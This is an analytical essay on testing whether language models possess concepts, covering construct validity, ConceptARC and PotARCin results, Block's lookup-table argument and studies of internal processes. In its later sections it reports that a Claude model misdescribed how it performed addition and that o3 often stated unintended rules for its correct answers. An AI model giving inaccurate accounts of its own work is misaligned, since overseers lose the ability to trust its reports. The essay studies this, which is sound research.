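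The link between consistency and mistakes rests on differences between only nine models. When the researchers compared concepts within the same model, the estimate fell to 0.147 and was far from statistically significant (*p* = 0.66). For example, knowing whether a model was more consistent on epilepsy or on asthma did not detectably help predict which it would make more mistakes about. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.5 to 0.8, so a modest relationship in either direction is still possible.

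The result also depends heavily on the test of incomplete reasons. Without that test, the estimate across models falls to 0.617 and is no longer significant (*p* = 0.236). Mancoridis and Hitzig point out that many of the medical mistakes are also omissions, such as a missing safety warning. But this does not explain the result, because a model scores well on the test by *recognising* that its reasoning is incomplete, which should help it to avoid omissions. One possible explanation, which the study does not test, is that models that more readily follow the instruction to leave something out also leave more out of their medical advice.

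### Self-agreement as a sign of having a concept

If a model writes a poem as an example of a haiku and then denies that it is one, the model must have been wrong at least once. Repeated disagreement is therefore evidence that the model doesn't have the correct interpretation, unless it is judging too strictly. Agreement is weaker evidence that the model does have the correct interpretation, because it can be wrong both times. For example, a person who thinks haiku have a 5-8-5 syllable pattern will write poems with that pattern and approve of them.

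Her consistency still bears on whether she has the concept. Burge's patient had the concept of arthritis although he was wrong about where it can occur. Similarly, one can say that she has the concept of a haiku but a false belief about the second line, and correcting that belief would fix all her mistakes. If a model uses one standard when it writes haiku and another when it judges them, there may be no single false belief to correct. Agreement between the two standards is evidence that the model's abilities to produce and to recognise haiku work together, as Bulov's account of concepts requires. A tester has to compare the model's answers with a standard that does not come from the model to find out whether those abilities apply to haiku or to something slightly different.

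## From test results to a verdict on concept possession

A tester who wants to know whether a model has the concept of a debt starts with scored answers. She has to infer from these which abilities the model has, such as telling a debt from a gift, and then decide whether those abilities are enough for having the concept. She can go wrong at either step, because the model may pass every question without the ability she meant to measure, or it may have some of the abilities but too few for the concept.

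### From answers to an ability

Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, illustrate the first inference by asking whether a man called Kevin can tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. Judging one vase correctly could be luck, so he has to succeed over many. Failing in a dark room doesn't show that he lacks the ability, because an expert would fail there too. And a perfect record is no evidence that he can detect forgeries if he has memorised the labels of these vases, or if he picks out the most battered ones and those happen to be the forgeries.

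Models succeed by coincidence too. BERT, an early language model, scored well on tests of judging whether a conclusion follows from given premises. In 2019 McCoy and colleagues showed that simple rules of thumb explained much of its success, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. Its performance dropped on examples where these rules gave the wrong answer.

Harding and Sharadin think most AI researchers use a definition that ignores this problem: a model can do X if it reliably succeeds at X in some conditions. They add a requirement from a long tradition in the philosophy of human ability, on which a person can do whatever she would succeed at if she tried. On their conditional analysis, a model can do X if there are background conditions in which it reliably succeeds at X whenever it "tries" to.

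Harding and Sharadin count only the trained network as the model. Background conditions are everything else that affects the output, including the wording of the prompt, any worked examples in it, and the procedure for choosing each word from the network's probabilities.

On their account, a model tries to do X when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at doing X. This does not require the model to have a mind. They suggest testing whether the output changes when the tester changes something that matters to X, and stays the same when she changes something that doesn't. Suppose a model answers "57" to "What is 23 + 34?" If it is adding, the answer should change when 23 becomes 24, but not when "What is" becomes "What is the sum of". If an earlier line of the prompt told the model to answer 57 whatever the question, it would still answer 57 after the number changed,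 so it was not trying to add. A model can also try to add and fail. For example, if its answers are always one too low, they change when they should but are always wrong.

The same test works for debts. If a story says that Ana lent Ben £50, the model's verdict on whether there is a debt should change when "lent" becomes "gave", but not when Ben becomes Carl.

The tester asks the model many questions under several sets of background conditions, discards the answers where the model was not trying, and checks how often it succeeded on the rest. If the model succeeds reliably under at least one set of conditions, it has the ability.

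Discarding answers can make a model look more capable than it is. Suppose a model gives stable and correct answers to 20 sums out of 100, but its answers to the other 80 change whenever the tester rewords the question. The behavioural test counts those 80 as cases where the model wasn't trying and discards them, so the model gets a perfect score on the remaining 20. Harding and Sharadin warn against crediting a model with an ability when it tries on only a narrow range of questions. The tester should report how many answers she discarded as well as the score on the rest.

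The clause "at least one set of conditions" is also permissive, because those conditions can include a prompt that helps the model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet predicted a person's behaviour much better after Gu and colleagues reminded it of its own answer about what that person knew. On the conditional analysis, this might be enough for it to have the ability, but a user who doesn't know to give the reminder won't benefit. Harding and Sharadin deal with such cases by distinguishing a general ability from a deployment-specific one. To test for the latter, the tester holds fixed whatever the user cannot change. It is safest to state the conditions along with the ability, for example that the model can predict behaviour from belief when reminded of the belief.

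The behavioural test also has acknowledged limits. In translation, almost any change to the input matters, so there are few irrelevant changes to try. No behavioural test can distinguish two abilities that always produce the same output, such as sorting triangular figures and sorting trilateral ones.

### Whether the test measures the ability

Kevin might also pass a fair test of the wrong ability. If all the vases come from the Yuan dynasty, his success is evidence about his ability to detect Ming forgeries only if the two kinds of vase are similar enough. A test's construct validity is the degree to which it measures what the tester wants to measure. Harding and Sharadin describe four of the ways psychologists assess it.

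A test has face validity if it looks like a good match for the ability. It has convergent validity if it gives the same results as other tests of the same ability. For example, models that can tell debts from gifts in short stories should also be able to do so in letters between relatives. A test has divergent validity if it is distinct enough from tests of other abilities. If scores on the debt stories rise and fall with scores on reading long texts about any subject, the stories may mostly measure reading. The potemkin study's payoff tables probably lacked divergent validity, because they tested much else besides the concept. A test has ecological validity for a particular use if its questions resemble those the model will face in that use.

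Convergent validity is hard to establish for models because when two tests of one ability disagree, one of them may be a bad test, or the model may have the ability in one setting and not in another. The history of a set of visual puzzles shows this problem and some ways to deal with it.

### Grouping puzzles by concept

In 2019 François Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and a rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

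Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023), in *The ConceptARC Benchmark*, argued that solving a single puzzle shows little about whether a program has a concept. A program may solve a counting puzzle with some other strategy that happens to work. They therefore wrote ten puzzles for each of 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" and "same and different", with three test grids per puzzle. In one puzzle about sameness, the solver must keep only the objects that have the same shape. In another it must keep the lines that run in the same direction, and in a third it must compare the two halves of a grid. A solver that has learned a trick for shapes will probably fail the puzzle about lines.

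With three guesses per grid, people's average scores ranged from 83% to 97% across the concepts, and GPT-4's from 3% to 33%. The program that had won an earlier ARC competition averaged 51%, which hides how much its scores varied by concept, from 23% on copying to 77% on extending a line to a boundary.

Two years later, models had caught up on this measure. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenAI's o3 on the puzzles, presented as grids of numbers, each number standing for a colour. With one attempt and access to Python, o3 produced 75.6% of the grids correctly. People, who saw pictures, had produced 73% correctly on their first attempt.

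The researchers also asked each model to state the rule it had found, and compared these rules with the ones the puzzles' designers intended. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by colour number, and removing the first two. This rule fits the examples, but it depends on numbers the designers assigned to the colours arbitrarily. About 27% of o3's correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% of people's.

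The comparison with people is less secure than these figures suggest. The researchers could not classify about 19% of the rules people gave for correct grids, so the true human figure could in principle be as high as 26%. People also saw no colour numbers that could mislead them, and nobody has tested whether they would use such numbers. But the results for o3 do not depend on the comparison. In about a quarter of its successes, o3 either misdescribed what it had done or used a pattern that would fail if someone renumbered the colours or moved the objects. It probably misdescribed its method only rarely, since the grid matched the stated rule in over 90% of the cases the researchers checked.

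When the models saw pictures, the share of correct grids instead understated how often they found the intended rule. Only 29.2% of o3's grids were correct, but 40.0% of its rules were the intended ones. The number grids and the pictures contain the same puzzles, so a test of the concept with good convergent validity should have given similar scores for both. The stated rules suggest that the scores differed because the models often had trouble reading a picture or drawing the answer, even when they had found the rule.

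Moskvichev and colleagues had written every puzzle by hand, and doubted that anyone could generate varied ones automatically without a system that already understood the concept. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) built a generator that combines a layout (such as a box with dots around it), a rule for selecting objects (those inside the box) and an action (turn them green). The program did not need to understand the concepts, because people had set the constraints that tie each combination to a concept. The researchers produced 100 new puzzles for each of the 16 concepts and reviewed all 1,600 by hand, correcting the 6.2% that were inconsistent or ambiguous. Another person, asked which concept each puzzle was about, chose the intended label 96.75% of the time.

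Each new puzzle has ten test grids. The best of the models tested, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63% of the grids. It solved at least one of the ten in 93% of puzzles but all ten in only 23%. With an independent 63% chance of solving each grid, it would have solved all ten in about 1% of puzzles. So its successes were concentrated in certain puzzles, as one would expect if it had fully worked out some of the rules. But in most puzzles it solved some grids and failed others, so if each puzzle had only one test grid, it would often have passed without being able to apply the rule reliably. The researchers tested only models that anyone can download, which are behind the strongest ones.

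Qwen's scores ranged from 83% on puzzles about the centre of a grid to 33% on counting. Google's Gemma-4-31B had a lower average, 58%, but did better than Qwen on four of the concepts, including "same and different". *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* (2026), a talk, proposes that the pattern of successes and failures in current models is unlike that of any natural intelligence. The ranking of concepts by difficulty here gives that idea little support. Models did worst on counting, "same and different" and "order", and people also scored lowest on "order" in the original puzzles. The models look less like people when they solve some grids of a puzzle and not others.

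A profile also depends on how the tester groups the questions. Mondorf and colleagues found that Qwen's activations grouped the puzzles by the action they required, such as recolouring or removing, more than by concept. A low score on "inside and outside" might therefore come from trouble with an action many of those puzzles require.

### Combining several abilities

A tester who has measured five abilities associated with a concept can average the scores, take the lowest, require the model to pass all five tests, or report the five scores separately.

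An average lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another. A model that scores 100% on four abilities and 0% on the fifth averages 80%, the same as a model that scores 80% on all five. If the missing ability is recognising debts, few people would say the two models are equally likely to have the concept. The lowest score reveals the gap but ignores the model's other scores. It also depends on how strictly the tester marks each test, since the hardest test to pass will often have the lowest score.

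If a model must pass all five tests to count as having mastered a concept, its five separate scores don't determine how many concepts it has mastered. Suppose it passes each test on 90% of concepts. If its failures are independent, it passes all five on 0.9⁵ of them, or 59%. If it fails every test on the same concepts, it passes all five on 90%. If it never fails two tests on the same concept, each test rules out a different 10%, and it passes all five on only 50%. The tester therefore has to record which concepts the model failed on each test.

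Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, provide real data of this kind. They took 400 ARC puzzles and tested five uses of each rule, adapting the design of the potemkin study. A model had to

- write a program that carries out the rule,
- judge whether five pairs of grids follow it,
- produce a new pair that follows it,
- repair a pair that breaks it,
- work backwards from a second grid to a possible first one.

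The table gives the percentage of rules passed over two runs, with the average of the five scores added.

| Model | Standard puzzle | Average of five | Lowest of five | All five | All five if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.1 | 83.4 | 75.9 | 58.2 | 40.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.2 | 80.7 | 73.6 | 46.6 | 34.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6 | 79.3 | 66.8 | 37.6 | 30.2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.4 | 73.0 | 63.5 | 38.6 | 20.1 |
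| MiniMax M2.5 | 72.9 | 61.8 | 42.4 | 20.6 | 8.1 |

Every model passed all five tests more often than it would have if its failures were independent, mainly because some rules are harder than others. The choice of method also changes the ranking. Claude is well ahead of Kimi on the standard puzzle and on the average, and slightly ahead on the lowest score. But Kimi passes all five tests for about as many rules as Claude does, because more of Kimi's failures fall on the same rules.

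Three of the models scored lowest on judging pairs. A model passed this test only if it judged all five pairs correctly, so one that judges about 95% of pairs correctly would pass only 77% of the time. A model's lowest score can therefore result from strict marking rather than a missing ability.

Whether a model passes all five tests on a rule also depends a good deal on chance. GPT-5.4 passed all five on 185 rules in one run and 188 in the other, but only 146 rules were the same in both. Beger and colleagues then took 20 rules on which it had passed all five tests and tested each rule ten more times, mostly with new questions. GPT-5.4 passed all five tests 70% of the time on average, and did so all ten times for only 5 of the 20 rules.

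On 50 new puzzles that the researchers wrote, the models passed all five on 1% to 8% of rules. At least two of the models had probably trained on the older puzzles, which may explain some of the difference, but the new puzzles also seem harder.

Each of the four methods suits some purposes better than others. Requiring every ability suits an account like Peacocke's, on which each inference in a short list is necessary for having the concept "and". It suits a cluster account badly, because someone can have the concept of arthritis without accepting that it occurs only in joints. For concepts like debt, a profile for each concept is the best record, because readers can calculate the other three figures from it but not the reverse. To turn the profile into a verdict, the tester still needs to know how much each result counts.

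### How much a pass counts

Passing a test is evidence that a system has a concept to the extent that systems with the concept are more likely to pass than systems without it. Suppose that models with the concept of a debt pass a certain test 95% of the time, and models without it pass 50% of the time because a shortcut often works. If a tester starts out thinking a model is equally likely to have the concept or lack it, then out of 200 models she expects 95 of the 100 with the concept to pass and 50 of the 100 without it. Of these 145 passing models, 95 have the concept, so a pass raises the probability that a model has it from 50% to about 66%.

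Suppose a model passes five tests like this one, and the results are independent given whether it has the concept. About 77 of the 100 models with the concept would pass all five (0.95⁵), but only about 3 of the 100 without it would (0.5⁵). A model that passes all five therefore has a 96% probability of having the concept.

But if the five tests are so alike that a model which passes one passes them all, the probability after five passes is still 66%, the same as after one. The shortcut that gets 50 of the models through the first test also gets them through the other four, and adding more tests of the same kind would not change the result. In practice, tests usually fall between these extremes. A tester who can ask only five questions will generally learn more from five that require different shortcuts than from five variations on one question.

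| Result | Probability that the model has the concept |
|---|---|
| Before any test | 50% |
| One pass | 66% |
| Five passes that share one shortcut | 66% |
| Five independent passes | 96% |
| Four independent passes and one failure | 57% |
| One failure | 9% |

A failure counts for more than a pass here, because models with the concept rarely fail. A model that passes all five independent tests has a 96% probability of having the concept, but one failure reduces that to 57%. If models with the concept failed more often, a failure would count for less, which is one reason to weigh results instead of requiring a perfect record. Even in this example, requiring a pass on all five tests would reject 23 of the 100 models with the concept.

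The quality of a test matters as much as variety. If models without the concept pass only 2% of the time, a single pass raises the probability that a model has the concept from 50% to 98%, which is higher than it would be after five independent passes of the weaker test. The third version of the wug experiment by Misra and colleagues improved on the second in this way by blocking a shortcut.

These percentages are illustrative. Nobody knows how often models without the concept of a debt would pass a given test, because there is no agreed way to identify such models independently. A tester can estimate the figure by building programs that use only a known shortcut and giving them the test, but the estimate does not cover shortcuts she has not thought of.

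The advantage of variety has limited experimental support. Using the same 20 rules, Beger and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 either each of the five PotARCin tests once or one of the tests five times. The five different tests exposed at least one failure in 25.5% of trials, and the repeated test did so in 20.2%. The difference is statistically significant (*p* = 0.03) but comes mostly from the task of producing new pairs. Without that task, the figures are 15.0% and 14.4%. The experiment covered only one model and only rules that the model had already passed. It counted failures without showing what caused them, so it did not directly test whether different questions guard against shared shortcuts.

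### Whether the results fit together

If a single concept lies behind a model's answers on several tasks, those answers should fit together. Two older studies tried to measure this.

Sahu, Cogswell and colleagues (2022), in *Unpacking Large Language Models with Conceptual Consistency*, asked whether one can predict a model's answer to a question from what else it knows about the concepts involved. If a model knows that trees grow on mountains and that mountains can have tundra, it should be more likely to answer correctly when asked whether a peak rises above the tree line. The researchers took multiple-choice questions from a test of common sense, found related facts in a database that links concepts by relations such as "used for" and "part of", and turned each fact into a yes-or-no question. Because some small models said yes to nearly everything, the researchers paired each true fact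 with a false one.

Sahu and colleagues tested models with up to 66 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions and on facts related to each question. They measured a model's conceptual consistency by how well its accuracy on the related facts predicted which questions it answered correctly. Consistency was moderate and generally increased with model size. They concluded that bigger models are more consistent as well as more accurate.

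Their measure does not fully support this conclusion. They used average precision, which is high when the questions with the best background scores are also the ones the model got right. But even with random background scores, average precision would be about equal to the share of questions the model got right, so a model that answers 60% of questions correctly would score about 0.6, and one that answers 30% correctly would score about 0.3. Larger models were more accurate, so their consistency scores would have risen anyway. To test whether consistency itself rose, one would have to compare each model's score with what random background scores would give for the same model.

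In *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*, Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023) compared whole sets of concepts. They used three tasks to measure how similar people judged 15 reptiles and amphibians and 15 tools to be. One group listed features, such as having claws. Another group chose which of two things was more like a given item, and a third rated the similarity of pairs from 1 to 7. The researchers turned the results of each task into a map that placed similar things close together, then calculated how much of the variation in one map's distances was accounted for by the other maps. The figures for people were 96%, 84% and 72%, even though the features came from Dutch-speaking Belgians and the other judgments came from Americans some years later.

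GPT-3 did the same tasks. The map built from its pair ratings accounted for less than half of the variation in either of its other maps. Its feature lists predicted people's pair ratings (89%) much better than they predicted its own. Suresh and colleagues concluded that the model might have no stable conceptual core behind its answers.

The results could also mean only that GPT-3 had trouble using a seven-point scale. Its feature lists and its choices between two things agreed at 72%, matching the lowest figure for people, and only its ratings were badly out of line. Trouble with the scale would make the ratings a poor measure of GPT-3's concepts, not evidence that it had none. A tester could check this by asking for ratings of something unrelated to the concepts, such as the lengths of lines described in words. If those ratings were just as erratic, the scale would be the problem.

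GPT-3 is long out of date, so the figures are not evidence about current models, but the method is still useful for testing whether a model organises a whole group of concepts the same way across tasks. No score for correct answers can show this. The method does not show whether that organisation is right, since a model could group toads with tools in all three tasks.

### Concepts that nobody has tested

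A good average score may also hide concepts that the test barely covers or that the model handles badly. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues, 2026) cites a set of mathematics problems on which a model scored 54% overall, but between 27% and 74% depending on the topic.

Topic labels are coarse, and someone has to assign them. Bohacek and colleagues therefore used features in the model's own activations, which a second network had extracted and another program had labelled. For each feature, they measured how strongly a benchmark's questions activate it. They also averaged the model's scores on those questions, giving more weight to questions that activate the feature more. If a feature's activation is 0.9 on a question the model got right and 0.1 on one it got wrong, the model scores 0.9 for that feature.

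They applied the method to a small Llama model and ten benchmarks. A few features were very common, including one for discussions of English football, while most were rare. About 1% never appeared, including one for regulatory compliance. In a separate analysis, they found that SWE-Bench, a widely used programming test, has little on compilers or computer security.

The method is better at finding gaps in benchmarks than gaps in models. If a model has no concept of a debt, it probably has no feature for debts, so the method cannot detect the gap. A low score for a feature can also have causes other than a poor grasp of the concept. If the debt feature is mainly active on compound interest problems, and the model gets these wrong because of arithmetic mistakes, it will have a low score for debts even if it understands them. Bohacek and colleagues acknowledge both limits and recommend adjusting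 for question difficulty in future work.

### When one kind of question is enough

Testing a cluster of abilities takes a lot of work. PotARCin required two programs for each of 400 puzzles, one to produce examples and one to check answers. In the 2025 ConceptARC study, one person classified each stated rule and a second reviewed it, which would be impractical for hundreds of thousands of answers.

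A single kind of question is enough when the tester only needs to know about one ability. If a bank wants a model to flag messages that mention a debt, it can test the model on a representative sample of messages without checking whether it can also explain why a gambling debt might not be binding. Harding and Sharadin make a similar point about Kevin, who could earn a living at an auction house that only sells vases he has memorised. One kind of question may also be enough to reject the claim that a model has a concept. If a model repeatedly fails to tell debts from gifts in clear cases, however the questions are worded, the tester can conclude that it lacks an ability central to the concept without testing its other abilities.

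A single kind of question can support a positive verdict if it is very difficult to pass without the concept, or if success on it reliably goes with the other abilities. Examiners often rely on the second condition when testing people, but the PotARCin results count against assuming it for models. Writing a correct program is about as demanding as a definition can be, yet when GPT-5.4 had written one that passed a puzzle's own examples, it still failed to produce a valid new pair 18% of the time and to work backwards 13% of the time.

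A cluster of tests is worth running when people will rely on the model in ways that nobody has tested. A model that advises people about their debts has to recognise debts in unfamiliar stories, work out who owes what, and revise its answer when a lender forgives part of a loan. The tester can limit the work by starting with two tests that a model is unlikely to pass by the same shortcut, such as sorting stories and predicting what a borrower would have to pay. If the model fails both, further tests are unlikely to change the verdict. If it passes both, she can add tests that differ from these two. If the results conflict, she should first check whether one of the tests is measuring something else, such as arithmetic.

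## When different internal processes give the same answers

Even if a tester varies her questions and blocks every shortcut she has thought of, a model may still pass by a process she hasn't thought of. Whether this matters depends partly on whether having a concept requires producing answers in a certain way. Philosophers debated this decades before language models, using a thought experiment about an imaginary machine.

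### A table of every conversation

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block imagined programmers who write down every sensible conversation that two people could type in an hour. The list is finite because English has a finite number of words and people type at a limited speed. When someone types a sentence, a machine that stores the list finds all the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. When the person replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences and prints the fourth sentence of one of them.

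The machine can reply sensibly to anything anyone types in that hour. Block held that it nevertheless "has the intelligence of a toaster", because its programmers thought of every reply in advance. He compared it with a man called Jones who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Jones makes brilliant moves, but they are no evidence that he is good at chess. Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing behind it. He claimed only that at least one kind of processing, looking everything up, rules intelligence out. He allowed that Martians whose reasoning didn't resemble ours would be intelligent.

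The argument also applies to concepts. The machine will define debts, sort them from gifts and say what follows from owing someone £50. An abilities theorist can accept that it has the concept of a debt, or can say that having the concept also depends on how a thinker exercises these abilities. Peacocke's condition for "and" takes the second option, because it requires a thinker to accept certain inferences because of their form, whereas the machine produces each one because it is on the list.

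One objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block considered an estimate that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences. If an hour's conversation contains 100 of them, the list has (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ entries, more than the number of particles in the universe. He also described a smaller machine that stores only one reply to each thing the person might say. Only the person's 50 sentences would then vary, which still leaves about 10⁷⁵⁰ conversations.

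Block replied that size is irrelevant, because his opponents were making a claim about what intelligence *is*, and a merely possible counterexample can refute such a claim. If they add that an intelligent system must avoid such an enormous search, they put a condition on the internal process and so accept his conclusion. *Behaviorism and psychologism* rejects his argument on other grounds, holding that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its processes. For example, a critic might point out that a list written last year contains nothing about this morning's news. Block had answered that a castaway who has heard no news for 25 years can still be intelligent.

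His reply works against the claim that having a concept consists in having certain abilities. It is less of a problem for a tester who treats abilities only as evidence, because no system she will ever test contains such a table. Millière and Buckner (2026) point out in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that language models memorise some of their training text word for word, but that they can memorise only a limited amount and also write text that was not in their training data.

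A lookup table for one fixed test, however, can be small. A benchmark with 500 published questions needs only 500 entries, and a model trained on those questions may have memorised many of the answers. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) note in *Deflating Deflationism* that outsiders can rarely check this, because developers usually keep their training data secret. Writing new questions helps, but it isn't clear how different they have to be from the published ones. If only the characters' names have changed, a memorised answer may still be correct.

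### The stop-sign detector

A network can also pass a test by an unintended process without storing any answers. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, describe a network trained on photographs that people have sorted into two piles, one with stop signs and one without. By the end of training, a light blinks for most photographs in the first pile and few in the second. They argue that this shows only that the network responds to some property, S, that most photographs in the first pile have and most in the second lack. S is probably a relation among pixel values too complicated for anyone to grasp. They see nothing in the training that gives us a reason to expect S and stop signs to go together in new photographs.

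Altered images show that being a stop sign and having S do not always go together. A few pieces of coloured tape on a sign, or a change to the pixels too faint for people to see, can stop the light from blinking or make it blink at something else. These responses are mistakes only if the network was detecting stop signs, and they are all correct if it was detecting S. Cappelen and Dever add that two networks trained on the same photographs can give different answers for new ones, because training involves some randomness. The networks must then be responding to different properties, which may have little in common beyond fitting the photographs tried so far.

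Cappelen and Dever understate what testing can establish. Suppose the network correctly classifies 1,000 new photographs taken at random on the same roads. If its error rate on such photographs were 0.3% or more, it would have had at most about a 5% chance of a perfect record (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The perfect record is therefore good evidence that S and stop signs occur together on those roads. It provides little evidence about photographs altered to fool the network, because the random sample did not include any.

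The ants that carried out living nestmates were also responding to something that normally goes with being dead. But Wilson and his colleagues could extract the chemicals and put them on a live ant, whereas nobody can say what S is, so it is harder to design a test that separates S from stop signs. A person can be fooled too, for example by a film prop, but unlike the detector, she can withdraw her judgment when she learns it is a prop. This difference matters more than the detector's error rate in deciding whether it has the concept.

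### The same picture from two networks

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, compared networks so simple that the researchers could see everything they do. Each network draws a single picture. Its input is the position of a point and its output is the colour of that point, so running it on every point produces the whole picture. The researchers could also plot each neuron's activation across all the points to see how the network built up the image.

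They used a skull, a butterfly and an apple from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A visitor chose one or more of 15 pictures as parents, and the site randomly changed the networks that generated them to produce the next generation. For comparison, the researchers gave a network with the same layout as each bred network random weights (the adjustable numbers on its connections) and trained it in the standard way to reproduce the finished picture. After 100,000 training steps on all 65,536 points of the picture, its output looked the same as the original.

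The two networks looked very different inside. In the bred skull network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and different neurons correspond to the eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, none of the 12 layers before the output appears to represent the two sides as symmetrical. When the researchers varied one weight at a time in the bred network, they found one that controlled how far the mouth opened and another that made the skull wink. In the trained network, changing a weight distorted the skull with no recognisable pattern. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation "fractured", because several separate pieces do the job of one, and "entangled", because changing one part of the picture spoils others.

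The researchers chose which of these changes to illustrate, but they published all of them. They also looked for order hidden in combinations of the trained network's neurons and found no sign of it. However, the networks were tiny, and each learned only one picture. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that a network trained on many skulls might learn that skulls are symmetrical. The experiment still shows that two networks can produce identical output while being organised very differently inside, so no question about the colour of a point would distinguish them. The difference should matter in further training, because small changes to the bred network produce other plausible skulls.

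For language models, Kumar and colleagues rely mostly on uneven behaviour as evidence. They asked GPT-3 how many things a person with 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers has, and it correctly answered 9 in all three trials. When the items were 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it answered 10 in all three. This suggests that it did not use a single procedure for adding. GPT-4 did not make this mistake, but that could be either because it had a single procedure or because it had enough separate ones.

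Their later example is less convincing. In April 2025, GPT-4o could replace the first, third, fifth and seventh numbers in a list, but it failed to do the same with the words in "I am coming for tomorrow that way", because each time it also changed "am". But "am" is ungrammatical once "I" is replaced, so the model may have identified the right words and corrected the grammar as well.

### Arithmetic by many narrow rules

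In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined how four language models with 6 to 70 billion parameters did simple arithmetic. They gave the models questions such as "226 − 68 =" and kept only the ones the models answered correctly. To find which parts of the network mattered, they replaced one part's activations with those from a different question and measured how much the answer's probability changed. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, the parts they identified accounted for 96% of the model's performance, and about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each later layer were enough.

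Most of these neurons followed narrow rules. One was strongly active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and it made all the answers in that range slightly more likely. Several such rules together can pick out one number. For instance, if a second neuron favoured answers ending in 8, only 158, 168 and 178 would fit both rules, and a third that favoured answers below 165 would leave 158, the correct answer. The researchers matched 91% of the most important neurons to at least one such rule. Some of the matches are rough, because the sums that activated a neuron most had to overlap only about 60% with the sums the rule covers.

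These models had neither memorised the answers one by one nor used a single method like the column subtraction that children learn. This alone doesn't show that they could not subtract, since people also use tricks, such as subtracting 68 by taking away 70 and adding 2. How far the method extends matters more. A child who can subtract three-digit numbers in columns can also subtract thirty-digit ones, but rules about particular ranges may not cover numbers outside them. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 processes every number up to 1,000 as a single unit, and the sums tested stayed within that limit. The models also had to answer in one step, whereas current models can write out their working.

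### A model's account of its own steps

Asking a model how it reached its answer may not reveal the process it used. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how one of the company's Claude models added 36 and 59. Kumar and colleagues quote one of the rules it used, "around 40 + around 50 is around 92". But when the Anthropic researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, which is to add the ones, carry the 1 and add the tens.

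Training can easily produce a model that explains a task one way and does it another. A model learns to explain addition from the explanations people write, but it learns to add by whatever process reduces its errors, and predicting text doesn't require the two to agree. A match between a model's explanation and its answer is therefore weak evidence that it used the process it described. When o3 stated a rule for a ConceptARC puzzle, its grid usually fitted the rule, but a model could also produce a grid by another process and then find a rule that fits it.

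An explanation that misreports how a model added two numbers may still be good evidence that the model can justify its answer, which is one of the abilities that go with the concept of addition. "Six and nine make fifteen, so carry the one" correctly justifies the answer 95, even if the model got there another way. Cappelen and Dever observe that people have always explained and justified their decisions without knowing how their brains are organised.

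Reasoning that a model writes down before it answers is more likely to be part of the process that produces the answer than an explanation it gives afterward, but a tester still has to check that the answer depends on that reasoning, as with the sentence about the tilting table.

### The map user and the mapmaker

Systems that give the same answers can also differ in what they are able to learn. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (Wu, 2026) describes two systems that have the same accurate map of six places, showing which of the 15 pairs of places have a passage between them. Both run the same search procedure on the map rather than looking up stored answers, so they can work out whether one place is reachable from another and which route is shortest, even for routes nobody has asked about before.

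Each system then receives reports about a different network of the same six places, covering all 15 pairs. One system records the reports as a new map and can find routes in the new network. The other keeps its old map, though it may once have been able to learn new ones. No question about the first network could have revealed this difference, because both systems give the same answer to every such question.

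Revealing the difference between the systems takes another kind of test, in which they have to learn a new network. Wu presents the example as a point of logic rather than a finding about any real model, and leaves open whether having a concept requires being able to acquire others. The system that cannot replace its old map still reasons well about routes.

Another of Wu's examples separates two ways of learning. Devices have four features, each present or absent, which gives 16 possible devices. One of six rules, such as "trigger and charge", determines which devices belong to a category. One system can work out the rule from labelled devices, and six well-chosen ones are enough. Another system cannot do this, but if someone states any of the six rules, it classifies all 16 devices correctly. A tester who always stated the rule would not notice the difference.

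Wu distinguishes five kinds of attribution, each with a further claim that needs evidence of its own:

| What the system has been shown to do | What one may attribute to it | What needs further evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Track the same thing across different presentations | Recognising that thing across variations of those kinds | Learning new distinctions from fresh evidence |
| Apply a rule or structure that it already has | Sorting and inferring throughout that domain, including untested cases | Discovering the rule or structure |
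| Learn repeatedly from complete descriptions | Learning when someone supplies a description | Learning from examples alone |
| Learn repeatedly from sufficient observations | Learning from observations of that kind | Choosing which observations to make |
| Retain and reuse what it learned across stated interruptions | Remembering under those conditions | Remembering for longer or in other conditions |

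These are separate abilities, not grades of intelligence. A system may keep a map for years without being able to make one, and another may make an excellent map but lose it when its memory is cleared. Similarly, a chatbot that learns a board game from the rulebook may be unable to work out the rules by watching games, or to remember them in the next conversation.

The table also lets a tester credit a system with more than she has tested. If she knows that the map is accurate and how the search procedure works, she can prove that it will find the shortest route between any two places without asking it many further questions.

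### Failing a test despite having the ability

A test can also miss an ability that a model has. For example, language models had difficulty counting the r's in "strawberry". As with the syllables of a haiku, the likely cause is that models read text in chunks, here perhaps "str", "aw" and "berry". Grzankowski and colleagues therefore compare the failure to a problem with perception rather than with counting.

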